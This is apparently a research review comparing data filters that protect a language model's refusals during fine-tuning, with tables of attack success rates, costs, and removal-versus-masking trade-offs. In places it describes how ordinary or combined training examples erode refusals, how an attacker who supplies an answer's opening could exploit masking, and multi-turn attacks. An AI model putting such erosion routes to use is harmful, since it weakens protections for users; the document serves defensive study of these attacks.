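The answer matters because customers often fine-tune a model to teach it unusual words. A hospital may want it to learn drug names, and a manufacturer may want it to learn part numbers. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that masking by surprise may hide useful text as well as private information if both are unfamiliar to the reference model, although they suggest that some of the text masked by mistake may be gibberish. A score that responds to surprise by accident could also flag useful text.

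## How much safety does multi-model filtering preserve, and at what cost?

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on data filtered with consensus DataShield answered about 15% of harmful requests, compared with 48% after training on unfiltered data and 24% with the best competing filter that removes whole examples. The advantage shrinks when competing methods are allowed to score the data with the target model. Scoring about 14,000 examples takes an hour or two, and models trained on the filtered data seem to stay useful. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because two later studies of similar filters left the method out of their comparisons and some of the supporting figures are more regular than independent measurements should be.

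### The main comparison

Wu and colleagues scored Alpaca and Dolly once, using Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B as source models. They removed the riskiest 20% of examples, or masked the riskiest 20% of segments, and then fine-tuned Phi-3-medium, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-3-12B, none of which they had used for scoring. Each run used LoRA, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and one pass through the data. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to HEx-PHI and HarmBench requests from 1 to 5, and Wu and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as harmful. Qi and colleagues counted only 5s, so their harmfulness rates are not comparable with these.

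The table gives the average ASR over the four target models and both benchmarks. The competing filters each used one source model.

| Method | Alpaca | Dolly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| Random removal | 42.3% | 42.6% | 42.4% |
| SEAL | 29.1% | 30.2% | 29.7% |
| Bi-Anchoring | 29.1% | 30.1% | 29.6% |
| LARF | 23.9% | 26.0% | 24.9% |
| SOT | 22.7% | 24.6% | 23.7% |
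| Consensus DataShield, removal | 15.9% | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| Random masking | 45.9% | 48.4% | 47.1% |
| TOSS | 42.7% | 44.9% | 43.8% |
| Consensus DataShield, masking | 14.1% | 15.6% | 14.9% |

With removal, consensus DataShield had a lower ASR than SOT in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, by 3.7 to 12.9 points. Chance could explain the smallest differences but not the whole pattern. The results still varied a lot between models. After removal, Gemma-3 trained on Dolly answered 5.5% of the HEx-PHI requests, while Phi-3 trained on the same data answered 25.2% of the HarmBench requests.

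Removing random examples from Dolly lowered the average from 51.0% to 42.6%, so some of the improvement on that dataset doesn't depend on risk scores. Random removal made much less difference on Alpaca.

The paper's abstract gives the reductions in ASR as 14.6% for removal and 32.3% for masking, compared with "state-of-the-art filtering and masking baselines". These figures match the gaps to two weaker baselines. The average ASR for removal is 14.6 points below that of SEAL, the weakest of the four competing removal methods, and the average for masking is 32.25 points below that of random masking, which uses no information about risk. The gaps to the strongest competitors are smaller, at 8.6 points for SOT and 28.9 for TOSS.

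Wu and colleagues do not seem to have put the competing filters at a disadvantage by using a poor source model. In a separate test, SOT's average ASR over the same targets was 27.0% with Qwen2.5 as the source and 30.2% with Mistral. Both are higher than SOT's averages in the main comparison, so that comparison probably used Llama-3, the best of the three sources for this purpose.

### When competing methods can use the target model

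The main comparison applies to a developer who wants to filter a dataset once and reuse it for several models. A company that fine-tunes its own model can score the data with that model instead. Wu and colleagues tested this case on Dolly by computing each competing method's scores with the target model. Consensus DataShield kept its three source models, so its averages stayed at 14.2% for removal and 15.6% for masking.

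| Method | ASR with another model's scores | ASR with the target's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Bi-Anchoring | 30.1% | 24.1% |
| LARF | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| SOT | 24.6% | 20.4% |
| TOSS | 44.9% | 25.4% |

TOSS improved most, by almost 20 points. Its gap to consensus DataShield's masking shrank from 29.3 points to 9.8, so about two-thirds of the gap came from moving the masks between models. When TOSS used another model's scores, it left Qwen3 and Gemma-3 less safe than training on unfiltered data did, on both datasets and both benchmarks. A company that can run TOSS on its own model would avoid most of this problem.

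The gap between SOT and consensus DataShield's removal shrank from 10.4 points to 6.1. On Phi-3 it almost disappeared. SOT's ASR was 19.8% on HEx-PHI and 25.7% on HarmBench, compared with 19.1% and 25.2% for consensus DataShield. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Scoring the data with the target model itself did not always help. On Gemma-3, Bi-Anchoring's average ASR was 15.5% with another model's gradients and 24.5% with Gemma-3's own. SEAL also did worse on Gemma-3 when it used Gemma-3's own scores. This fits the earlier evidence that some models are better at scoring data, whichever model is then trained on it.

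Consensus DataShield still leads SOT by about six points and TOSS by about ten. The researchers attribute this lead to a better measure of risk, but they did not give the competing methods three source models. Averaging SOT's weights or LARF's scores over the same three models would test that explanation and might close part of the gap.

### Usefulness and a second judge

GPT-4o judged usefulness by comparing each fine-tuned model's answers to SlimOrca instructions with the same model's answers before fine-tuning. A win rate above 50% means that fine-tuning improved the answers. The average win rate was 68.1% with no filter, 67.7% with consensus DataShield's removal and 67.2% with its masking. Random removal averaged 66.5%, SOT 66.0% and TOSS 65.2%.

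According to these figures, removing the riskiest fifth of the data reduces usefulness less than removing a random fifth. This is a little surprising, because the flagged examples tend to be the long, open-ended answers that a general assistant should learn from. SlimOrca is mostly reasoning and question-answering tasks, so it may not reveal a loss in brainstorming or creative writing.

The win rates are also strangely regular. On Dolly, removal with consensus DataShield lowered the win rate by 0.4 points on all four target models. Random removal lowered it by 1.7 on all four, LARF by 2.0, SOT by 2.2 and TOSS by 3.0. For every method compared, the loss varied by at most 0.2 points across the models, although the models come from three developers and range from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

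Measured win rates normally vary more than this. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 67% has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and reducing that error to 0.1 points would take over 200,000 comparisons. Using the same instructions for every model and averaging several runs would reduce the noise, but not usually to this level.

A second set of figures has a similar problem. Wu and colleagues repeated the evaluation of Phi-3 and Qwen3 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, to check that the results did not depend on GPT-4o. The averages for these two models hardly changed:

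| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 53.7% | 53.5% |
| SOT | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| TOSS | 43.9% | 44.3% |
| Consensus DataShield, removal | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Consensus DataShield, masking | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The 120 ASRs and win rates in the repeated evaluation all differ from the GPT-4o figures by 1.0 to 2.0 points, some higher and some lower. Taken at face value, this is excellent agreement, but if the differences were spread evenly between −2 and 2, about half of them would be smaller than 1 point.

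The cause of these patterns is unclear. The main ASRs may still be correct, but the second judge adds little support for them until somebody can inspect the graded answers. An independent run of even one target model would be more informative.

### Full fine-tuning and larger models

The main experiments used LoRA, which usually damages refusals less than updating all the weights, so Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and a Qwen2.5 model with full updates. The average ASR over both datasets and both benchmarks was 38.8% with no filter and 38.2% after random removal. Consensus DataShield lowered it to 13.7% with removal and 15.0% with masking. The filter helped about as much as it did with LoRA.

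However, the full fine-tuning in this experiment was mild. After training on unfiltered Alpaca, Qwen3's ASR on HEx-PHI was 33.5% with full updates and 32.1% with LoRA. Full updates did far more damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1. The filter remains untested under training that damages refusals so severely.

Random removal lowered the average ASR of Qwen3 and Gemma-3 by 8.2 points with LoRA on Dolly, but by only 0.5 points with full updates on the same data. The amount of data removed was the same in both cases, so some of the apparent benefit with LoRA may be due to chance or to another difference in the training.

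Training settings affect both the need for a filter and its results. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven specific tasks at two learning rates. The higher rate, $2\times10^{-4}$, usually gave better task accuracy but damaged safety considerably more than $2\times10^{-5}$. Customers who care mainly about accuracy may therefore choose the higher rate. Wu and colleagues' main results cover only one rate, which lies between these two.

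The filtered data also helped two much larger models. The next table gives their ASRs after training on Dolly.

| Target model and benchmark | Random removal | Removal | Random masking | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HEx-PHI | 19.3% | 9.8% | 26.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 28.7% | 17.6% | 33.1% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, HEx-PHI | 52.1% | 32.7% | 58.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3-70B, HarmBench | 64.8% | 37.8% | 69.2% | 32.3% |

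Scores from models with seven or eight billion parameters can evidently help protect a model nine or ten times as large. But each target model shares a family with a source model, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3-8B, so this is an easier test of transfer than the main test. Even with that advantage, Llama-3-70B still answered about a third of the harmful requests. The experiment did not include LARF, SOT or TOSS, so it cannot show whether consensus DataShield keeps its lead at this size.

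### Code and mathematics

Wu and colleagues also removed 20% of the examples from CodeAlpaca, a set of about 20,000 programming tasks, and from MathInstruct, a set of worked math problems. They compared consensus DataShield only with random removal.

On CodeAlpaca, the average ASR over the four main target models was 30.0% with the filter and 40.1% with random removal, a reduction of about a quarter, compared with almost two-thirds on Alpaca and Dolly. LARF's reductions on code were also modest. Programming answers may differ less in risk than answers to general instructions, or the reference set of harmful requests and refusals may be poorly suited to identifying which programming answers weaken safety.

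Fine-tuning on MathInstruct left the filter little damage to prevent. The average ASR was only 4.9% after random removal, compared with 2.2% with the filter. On HEx-PHI, the filtered Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 models had ASRs of 0.2% and 0.1%, less than one harmful answer per run on average.

In He and colleagues' experiments, however, fine-tuning on random school math problems badly weakened Llama-2's refusals. Those experiments used a different model, training settings and answer format, so a developer cannot assume that another mathematical dataset is safe because this one was.

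Compared with random removal, the filter also raised scores by 0.4 to 1.8 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and by 0.6 to 1.9 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test. Gains this small may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the filter removed especially useful programming or mathematical examples.

### How much to remove

The researchers repeated the experiment with budgets from 10% to 80%. They do not name the dataset, but the results fit smoothly with the main Alpaca figures and not with the Dolly ones, so the table uses the Alpaca results for 0% and 20%. Each figure is the average ASR over the four target models and two benchmarks.

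| Budget | Random removal | Removal | Random masking | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 24.7% | 47.8% | 22.6% |
| 20% | 42.3% | 15.9% | 45.9% | 14.1% |
| 40% | 38.0% | 12.0% | 40.7% | 10.6% |
| 60% | 31.6% | 8.0% | 34.0% | 6.8% |
| 80% | 24.1% | 4.6% | 24.3% | 4.1% |

Removing the riskiest 10% of examples made the models about as safe as removing 80% at random. If the figures are right, this is the clearest sign that the ranking finds damaging data, because removing the same amount at random controls for the effect of training on less data. Removing the next 10% lowered the ASR by another 8.8 points, and removing the 20% after that lowered it by only 3.9. Removing 20% is therefore a reasonable default, although a company with stricter safety needs could remove more.

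The researchers give no usefulness scores for these budgets, so the table cannot show how removing more data affects usefulness. They acknowledge that larger budgets may remove useful training data. Removing 80% of Alpaca would leave about 8,000 of its 39,799 examples, which might be enough to teach a general style but perhaps not a specialised task.

Higher budgets do not help with every dataset or filter. On Tulu 3, the gradient filter of Reddy and colleagues stopped helping before the budget reached 40%. Their comparison filter, a language model that rated how safe each text was, stopped helping even earlier. With that filter, the ASR of Llama-3.2-1B fell from 38% to 35% at a budget of 10%, then rose to 39% at 20% and 43% at 40%. The best budget depends on how many damaging examples a filter can find before it starts removing ones that support refusals.

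### How close filtered models come to the originals

A company needs to know whether a filtered model is as safe as the original model, but Wu and colleagues compare filtered models only with other fine-tuned ones. An ASR of 15% after filtering could mean that the filter prevented nearly all the damage or that the models became several times less safe, depending on the original models' ASR.

After training on MathInstruct with data removed at random, Phi-3 answered 2.7% of the HEx-PHI requests. Its rate before fine-tuning was probably also low, unless training on mathematics made it safer. If the original rate was low, the 17% to 19% that Phi-3 answered after training on filtered Alpaca or Dolly is well above it.

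Zhang and colleagues did test the original models in their work on compliance DataShield, and their results depended heavily on the benchmark. The table compares some of their DirectHarm4 results with those on the other two benchmarks.

| Model and dataset | Benchmark | Original | No filter | Compliance DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | HEx-PHI | 10.7% | 51.4% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | HarmBench | 6.5% | 51.5% | 12.5% |
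| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | DirectHarm4 | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | HEx-PHI | 7.9% | 59.7% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | HarmBench | 9.5% | 80.0% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | DirectHarm4 | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |

With the filter, Qwen2.5 answered harmful requests at almost exactly its original rate on HEx-PHI, but it answered nearly three times as many as the original model on DirectHarm4. Wu and colleagues used HEx-PHI and HarmBench but not DirectHarm4, so their results may understate the remaining damage. They also did not compare consensus DataShield with compliance DataShield.

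How safe the source models are to begin with also matters. In the *DataRx* experiments, Mistral-7B answered 65.5% of the DirectHarm4 requests before any fine-tuning, far more than Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. Wu and colleagues used a slightly newer version of Mistral as one of their three safety-aligned source models. Unless that version is much safer, a third of the consensus score comes from a model that often fails to refuse. It may still be able to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, but replacing it with a safer model would be worth testing.

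### Memory and time

The researchers measured the cost of scoring about 14,000 Dolly examples before fine-tuning Gemma-2-27B.

| Method | Peak total memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 291 GB | 835 minutes |
| TOSS | 242 GB | 675 minutes |
| Bi-Anchoring | 168 GB | 503 minutes |
| LARF | 65 GB | 133 minutes |
| Consensus DataShield, masking | 58.1 GB | 118 minutes |
| Consensus DataShield, removal | 47.9 GB | 64 minutes |

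Consensus DataShield needs only forward passes through three fairly small models, while SEAL and TOSS train models and Bi-Anchoring computes gradients. The three source models have about 23 billion parameters in total, or roughly 46 GB at two bytes each, so the researchers probably loaded all three at once. A developer with less memory could load them one at a time and save the scores, which would cut peak memory use to about a third.

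The comparison with LARF is less favourable to DataShield than it looks. LARF also needs only forward passes, and it apparently uses more compute here because it runs on the 27-billion-parameter target. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a different type of GPU, LARF scored 10,000 Alpaca examples with Llama-3-8B in about 10 minutes, using 16.6 GB of memory. At the speed in the table, consensus DataShield would take about 44 minutes to score 10,000 Dolly examples with its three models. It therefore saves time over LARF only when LARF would score the data with a much larger target model. The compute comparison omits SOT, the strongest competitor.

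Even gradients can be quick to compute when the source model is small. Reddy and colleagues computed them for only the last four blocks of the model and compressed the results, which let them process all of Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight GPUs, or about 0.03 seconds of GPU time per example. Consensus DataShield's removal took about 0.26 seconds per example, although on different hardware. At that rate, Tulu 3 would take almost three days.

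Consensus DataShield has an advantage when a developer trains several models on the same data, because its scores can be reused. In the main experiment, one hour of scoring served all four target models, whereas a method that relies on the target's own signals has to score the data again for each one.

### Conditions nobody has tested

Wu and colleagues removed safety-related examples from their datasets and added no harmful ones, so their results apply to ordinary data that happens to weaken refusals, not to customer uploads that pair dangerous requests with compliant answers. Openly harmful answers should score highly because the unsafe subspaces come from such answers, but a fixed budget fails if they make up more than 20% of the data. Hu and colleagues varied the share of harmful data when they tested GradShield, and the same test would suit consensus DataShield.

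The fine-tuning data was also in English and mostly general, and Wu and colleagues leave other languages and specialist fields to future work. A later study, *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), compares methods for choosing medical training data, including SEAL and two general methods, LESS and DSIR. LESS keeps the examples whose gradients most resemble those of a small target set, and DSIR matches the frequencies of words and short phrases. The study does not include Consensus DataShield as a baseline.

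Reddy and colleagues' October 2026 study also leaves it out. They trained each model three times and reported standard errors, which reached 2.6 points for the ASR under their optimised-string attack. A replication of consensus DataShield could do both. Wu and colleagues averaged several runs but did not report how much the runs differed.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the models with ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to a harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions. Their filter lowered the attack's success rate, which started between 42% and 47% on the four models, by only 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points. On every model, the drop was smaller than for the optimised strings. Wu and colleagues tested only plain harmful requests, so the large reductions they report may not hold when a user spreads a request over several turns.

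All the source and target models in the experiments have open weights and date from 2024 or 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 have had more extensive safety training, which could make them harder to damage or change which examples damage them. Companies that own such models could run the filter unchanged, because the scoring never uses the target model. They would still have to fine-tune the target on the filtered data to find out whether scores from much older and smaller models protect it.

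## Is it better to remove whole examples or to mask parts of them?

Neither is better for every dataset. The strongest result for masking comes from TOSS, but in that experiment the limit on whole-example removal was too low to take out all the harmful examples. On ordinary data, consensus DataShield left models about equally safe whether it removed examples or masked words. In pretraining experiments, filtering smaller pieces of text clearly worked better, but those experiments tested how to keep knowledge out of a model, not how to preserve its refusals.

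### The case for finer units

A long answer can contain a few words that weaken refusals and many more that teach the task, and removing the whole example loses both. Li, Liu and colleagues, who developed TOSS, argue that removal is therefore especially wasteful for harmless-looking examples, and that a filter should judge individual tokens instead.

Suppose each of 1,000 answers has 200 words, ten of them risky. Removing the answers discards all 200,000 words, while a perfect mask excludes only the 10,000 risky ones. This advantage assumes that the filter can find the risky words and that the other 190,000 do no damage. The second assumption is doubtful if, as an experiment by He and colleagues suggests, putting an answer in list form is harmful in itself.

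The argument for masking is also weaker for openly harmful examples. The ones Li, Liu and colleagues publish include an invented address for the dark web and a false, racist claim about eyesight. A developer would not want a model to learn any part of these answers, so masking only part of them preserves nothing useful and may leave some of the false text in the training loss.

### TOSS against whole-example removal

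In their main experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on SEAL's mixture of 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. TOSS masked 10% of the response tokens, and SEAL removed 10% of the examples. The table gives win rates against a model trained on all the data, along with keyword-based attack success rates (ASRs).

| Measure | No filter | Random masking | SEAL | TOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
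| Win rate, Anthropic's harmful requests | 50% | 52.5% | 58.2% | 88.8% |
| Win rate, HEx-PHI | 50% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 87.5% |
| Win rate, SlimOrca (usefulness) | 50% | 48.0% | 57.4% | 68.4% |
| ASR, Anthropic's harmful requests | 96.3% | 93.3% | 86.9% | 78.9% |
| ASR, HEx-PHI | 87.0% | 82.7% | 73.9% | 54.5% |

TOSS did better than SEAL on every measure and won 78.3% of direct comparisons with it on HEx-PHI. But a model with a high win rate can still be unsafe. Judging by its ASR, the model that won 87.5% of comparisons on HEx-PHI failed to refuse more than half of the requests.

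The budget put SEAL at a disadvantage. SEAL could remove only 10% of the 112,000 examples, or 11,200, so even a perfect ranking would have left 10,800 harmful examples in the training data. TOSS could mask 10% of the response tokens instead. If the harmful answers were half as long as the ordinary ones, they would contain about 11% of those tokens, and TOSS could have masked nearly all of them.

A larger budget might not have helped SEAL much, however. Shen and colleagues removed 20% of the same mixture, enough to eliminate every harmful example if the ranking were perfect, and SEAL's win rate on HEx-PHI was 69.3%, almost the same as here. This suggests that SEAL ranked the examples poorly, so the main experiment compares two scoring methods as well as two units. Li, Liu and colleagues report that TOSS stayed ahead at every budget they tried, but that doesn't show how much of its lead came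 from the scoring method and how much from the unit.

A closer comparison came from an ablation that kept TOSS's token scores but removed whole examples, choosing those with the highest average scores. The resulting model was considerably less safe and less useful than the one trained with token masking. This is the best evidence in the study for filtering in smaller units, although removing 10% of the examples would again have left at least 10,800 harmful ones. Removing 20% would have been a fairer test.

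The researchers also varied the share of harmful data while keeping the 10% budget. On HEx-PHI, TOSS's lead over SEAL was 6.3 points with 30% harmful data, 4.2 with 50% and 9.6 with 70%, compared with 18.7 in the main experiment. At a 70% share, neither method could exclude most of the harmful material. The study reports no ASRs for these runs, so the models from both methods may have beaten the unfiltered model and still been very unsafe.

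When SlimOrca was mixed with harmless-looking examples instead of harmful ones, TOSS's safety advantage over SEAL disappeared on HEx-PHI, where their win rates were 55.8% and 55.6%. On Anthropic's requests, TOSS led by 5.7 points. It kept a larger lead in usefulness, 60.6% to 52.4%, but one of its two scoring models was trained on data from SlimOrca's source, so part of that lead may come from favouring text that resembles the test.

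Results on a second task make it less likely that this explanation is complete. When the fine-tuning data contained 45,000 mathematics problems and 11,000 harmful examples, accuracy on GSM8K was 58.6% without a filter, 60.6% with SEAL and 63.0% with TOSS.

### Removal and masking with consensus DataShield

Consensus DataShield allows a closer comparison because its removal and masking versions use the same source models and the same safe and unsafe subspaces. They still compute scores differently, since removal uses the hidden state at the end of the answer and masking uses the change in hidden state at each word. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment on Alpaca and Dolly, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 15.1% with removal and 14.9% with masking.

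This near-tie hides differences between models. Masking was safer for Phi-3 in all four tests, with an average ASR of 14.8% against 21.3% for removal. For the other three models, removal was slightly safer on average, at 13.0% against 14.9%. On Dolly, the HarmBench results for those three models clearly favour removal:

| Target model | Removal | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 25.2% | 18.6% |
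| Qwen3-4B | 16.1% | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 18.6% | 27.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11.6% | 18.1% |

The choice of benchmark also matters. The next table averages the ASRs from three of Wu and colleagues' experiments. The main experiment and the full fine-tuning experiment cover both datasets, while the experiment on larger models covers only Dolly.

| Experiment | Benchmark | Removal | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
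| Main, with LoRA | HEx-PHI | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| Main, with LoRA | HarmBench | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | HEx-PHI | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | HarmBench | 16.8% | 19.9% |
| 70B and 72B models | HEx-PHI | 21.3% | 18.1% |
| 70B and 72B models | HarmBench | 27.7% | 23.3% |

In the first two experiments, masking did better than removal on HEx-PHI and worse on HarmBench, but this pattern did not hold for the larger models. The results therefore don't show that masking protects against only some kinds of harmful request, and a developer cannot use them to predict which method will be safer for a new model.

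Masking did not preserve more usefulness either. Its average win rate on SlimOrca was 0.5 points lower than removal's, and random masking's was 0.6 points lower than random removal's. These differences are small, but they do not support the claim that removing whole examples wastes more useful training data.

One reason may be that Alpaca and Dolly contain many similar examples. Losing one answer about healthy eating matters little if several others teach the same thing. Masking leaves gaps in answers throughout the dataset, and words such as names are often the information an answer is meant to give.

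### Removing knowledge during pretraining

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering tokens with filtering whole documents. They aimed to keep medical knowledge out of models during pretraining while preserving related subjects such as biology. One classifier labelled individual tokens as medical, and another labelled whole documents.

Their comparison avoids the budget problem in the TOSS experiment. For models with 521 million parameters, they adjusted both classifiers to filter between 3% and 50% of all tokens, trained a model at each setting, and measured its loss on medical and biological text. For the same intended rise in medical loss, token filtering caused a smaller unintended rise in biology loss.

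Token filtering had a very large advantage in Rathi and Radford's biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. They estimated that a model trained on unfiltered text would need about 30 times less computation to reach the same medical loss as a model trained with document filtering, and more than 7,000 times less to match one trained with token filtering. However, the higher figure comes from replacing medical tokens with a placeholder, whereas TOSS and consensus DataShield leave masked text in the input.

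In another test, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text to see how much text the models needed to regain the missing ability. Loss masking doubled that amount compared with document filtering, and adding the placeholder increased it by a further factor of about four. In this test, hiding the text made more difference than filtering tokens instead of documents.

The comparison with refusals is loose. A model trained from scratch learns medicine from its training text, so removing that text can prevent the learning. A safety-aligned model usually already has the knowledge to answer harmful requests, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to use that knowledge. Medical content is also recognisable from the text, while examples that degrade safety may be about harmless-looking topics such as parenting or burgers. Rathi and Radford note that pretraining filters are hard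 to get right when a developer wants to control a model's behaviour rather than its abilities.

Their results also depended heavily on accurate labels. When they flipped labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Token-level risk scores probably contain many more errors than these medical labels. A researcher can check whether "catheter" is a medical word, but has no comparable way to check whether "Weiss" weakens refusals.

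The case for precision does carry over. If an identifiable short passage causes the damage and the surrounding text is useful, a finer filter can prevent the damage while losing less of the useful text. Tyagi and colleagues' experiment with programmers' quirks suggests that this applies to habits as well as facts, since masking the quirks stopped the model from learning most of them. But those quirks appeared in specific places in the text, and a general tendency to comply may not.

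### What a model learns from masked text

Loss masking removes a token as a prediction target but leaves it as context for later tokens. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated these two roles in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* by training GPT-2-large on web text with about 10% of the tokens replaced. In one version the wrong tokens appeared only as prediction targets, and in another they appeared only in the context while the model still had to predict the correct text.

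The researchers compared random replacements with plausible ones that a small language model had chosen to fit the preceding words. Plausible replacements damaged the trained model's predictions on clean text less than random ones when used as targets, but more when used as context. A wrong word that fits the sentence is easy to learn to predict, but it misleads the model about what comes next.

When Yuan and colleagues masked the loss on plausible wrong tokens in pretraining, the damage from those tokens did not shrink, even when the exact positions were known. Adding a marker to the input at the same positions undid about 40% of the damage. The damage was a general drop in accuracy, so the results don't apply directly to refusals, but they show that even a perfectly placed mask can fail when the harm comes from tokens that remain in the context.

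Masking only the "Sure" that opens a compliant answer may have a similar effect, because the model still learns to give help after that word. An attacker who can supply the start of the model's answer might exploit this. Removing the whole example avoids the problem because it takes both the opening and the continuation out of the training data.

A model can also benefit from learning to respond to text without learning to write it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models trained on text containing an invented "quarantine" token. The researchers masked the loss on that token, so the models learned to condition on it but not to produce it. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model trained with the mask was much safer than one trained without it, though the researchers do not know why.

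A fine-tuning filter could also replace risky words with a placeholder, but neither Li, Liu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested this.

### Concentrated and spread-out risk

Averaging token scores can hide a short risky passage in a long answer. The table shows three invented answers, with the scores representing the damage each token would do:

| Answer | Tokens | Scores | Total | Average |
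|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2 for five tokens, 0 for the rest | 10 | 0.05 |
| B | 20 | 0.1 for every token | 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 200 | 0.05 for every token | 10 | 0.05 |

A filter that ranks examples by their average score would remove B first, although A and C would each do five times as much damage. This could explain part of the poor result Li, Liu and colleagues got when they averaged TOSS's scores. They did not try ranking examples by their total score or by their few riskiest tokens, either of which would put A ahead of B.

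Masking works very well for A, where excluding five tokens removes all the risk, but badly for C. Masking the riskiest 10% of the tokens in A and C together would remove all 10 units of damage from A but only 1.75 from C. No individual word in C stands out, so getting rid of most of its damage would require removing the whole answer.

Consensus DataShield and LARF score each example from the hidden state at the end of the answer, not from an average. That state can retain information about an earlier passage, but it may mostly reflect the last few words. The dilution argument therefore applies less directly to these methods, which may be one reason removal did relatively better in Wu and colleagues' experiments than in the TOSS ablation.

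Safety-degrading data could contain both answers like A, such as those with a single compliant opening, and answers like C, such as long lists whose form weakens safety. Removal and masking gave nearly equal results on Alpaca and Dolly, which is consistent with such a mixture, but nobody has measured how the damage is distributed within real answers.

### Equal percentages are not equal amounts

Wu and colleagues used a 20% budget for both versions of consensus DataShield, but 20% of examples can contain much more text than 20% of segments, because filters based on hidden states tend to flag long answers. If responses in the riskiest fifth of a dataset were 1.5 times the average length, removing those examples would discard 30% of the response text. Masking a fifth of the one-word segments would exclude about 20% of the words, though possibly a larger share of the tokens.

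Removing a fifth of the examples also shortens training, since a single pass through the data then has about a fifth fewer weight updates. Masking a fifth of the segments leaves the number of updates the same, and the model still has to process all the text. Because the usual optimisers rescale gradients, each update may be about as large as before. Removal therefore gives the model less opportunity to drift from its original weights, even when the filtering is inaccurate.

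This may be why random removal was safer than random masking in Wu and colleagues' main experiment. Random masking had a higher ASR than no filter in eight of the 16 comparisons. With full fine-tuning, it raised the ASR in all 12 comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.6 points, while random removal lowered it slightly in all 12. The unchanged number of updates could explain why random masking doesn't help, but not why it makes models less safe. Wu and colleagues don't explain this, and the increases under full fine-tuning are small.

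This difference makes the near-tie between the two versions harder to interpret. Masking started from a worse baseline and still ended up about as safe as removal, so its scores may have identified the risky material better. But removal may owe some of its safety to discarding more text and training for fewer steps.

A fairer experiment would exclude the same number of response tokens with each method and use the same number of updates. Alternatively, researchers could test several budgets and compare usefulness at the same level of safety, as Rathi and Radford did. Wu and colleagues found masking slightly safer than removal at every budget they tested, but without usefulness scores, their tests can't show which method is better.

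### Choosing a unit for a dataset

It is usually better to remove openly harmful examples whole, because the model has little useful to learn from them and masking leaves their text in the context. The filter must remove enough examples to cover them all, which favours an adaptive threshold like GradShield's over a fixed percentage.

Masking suits long, valuable texts whose unwanted material is short and easy to identify. For example, it could suit a set of technical reports with a few dangerous instructions, or a small specialist dataset whose examples are hard to replace. The developer should inspect the mask first, in case it covers words the model is supposed to learn. For tasks with one-word answers, masking the word removes the entire answer from the loss, so it has no advantage over removing the example.

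For large, general instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, removal is the more practical default. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it was about as safe as masking, and scoring took roughly half as long. It also makes the training run shorter. A developer who has the compute for two runs could try both methods on the intended model, since Phi-3 and the Gemma models gave opposite results. A filter could also remove the worst examples and then mask the riskiest passages in the rest, though Wu and colleagues tested the two methods only separately.

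## What can a data filter miss, and which other defences cover the gap?

A data filter can miss harm that comes from a combination of examples, because it scores each example or segment separately. It can also miss traits that a model picks up from unrelated text written by a copy of itself, especially if other models do the scoring. Other defences strengthen the model before fine-tuning, limit harmful gradients during training, or audit the finished model. In tests, several of them greatly reduced the damage from openly harmful data, but there is little evidence that they prevent the gradual damage from ordinary data. None of them can stop somebody who downloads a model's weights and fine-tunes the model on their own.

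### Harm that no single example contains

A filter that ranks examples or segments assumes that harm lies in the individual unit and adds up across the dataset. If $d(z)$ is the damage that unit $z$ does, the damage from a dataset $S$ is then

$$D(S) \approx \sum_{z\in S} d(z)$$

and removing the units with the highest $d(z)$ is the best use of a fixed budget. But two units can also do damage together that neither does alone. Writing $c(z,z')$ for this extra damage gives

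$$D(S) = \sum_{z} d(z) + \sum_{z<z'} c(z,z') + \dots$$

where the dots stand for groups of three or more. A filter that scores units separately has no estimate of $c$.

Suppose one training answer explains that messages from the night desk come from pharmacists, and another that pharmacists may have any dosage information they ask for. Each answer is harmless alone, but a model trained on both might give dangerous information to anyone who mentions the night desk.

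The same thing can happen in the weights. For example, a model might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, that both start at 0, and a safety loss equal to their product. Training on example A raises $a$ to 1, and training on example B raises $b$ to 1.

| Training data | $a$ | $b$ | Safety loss $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
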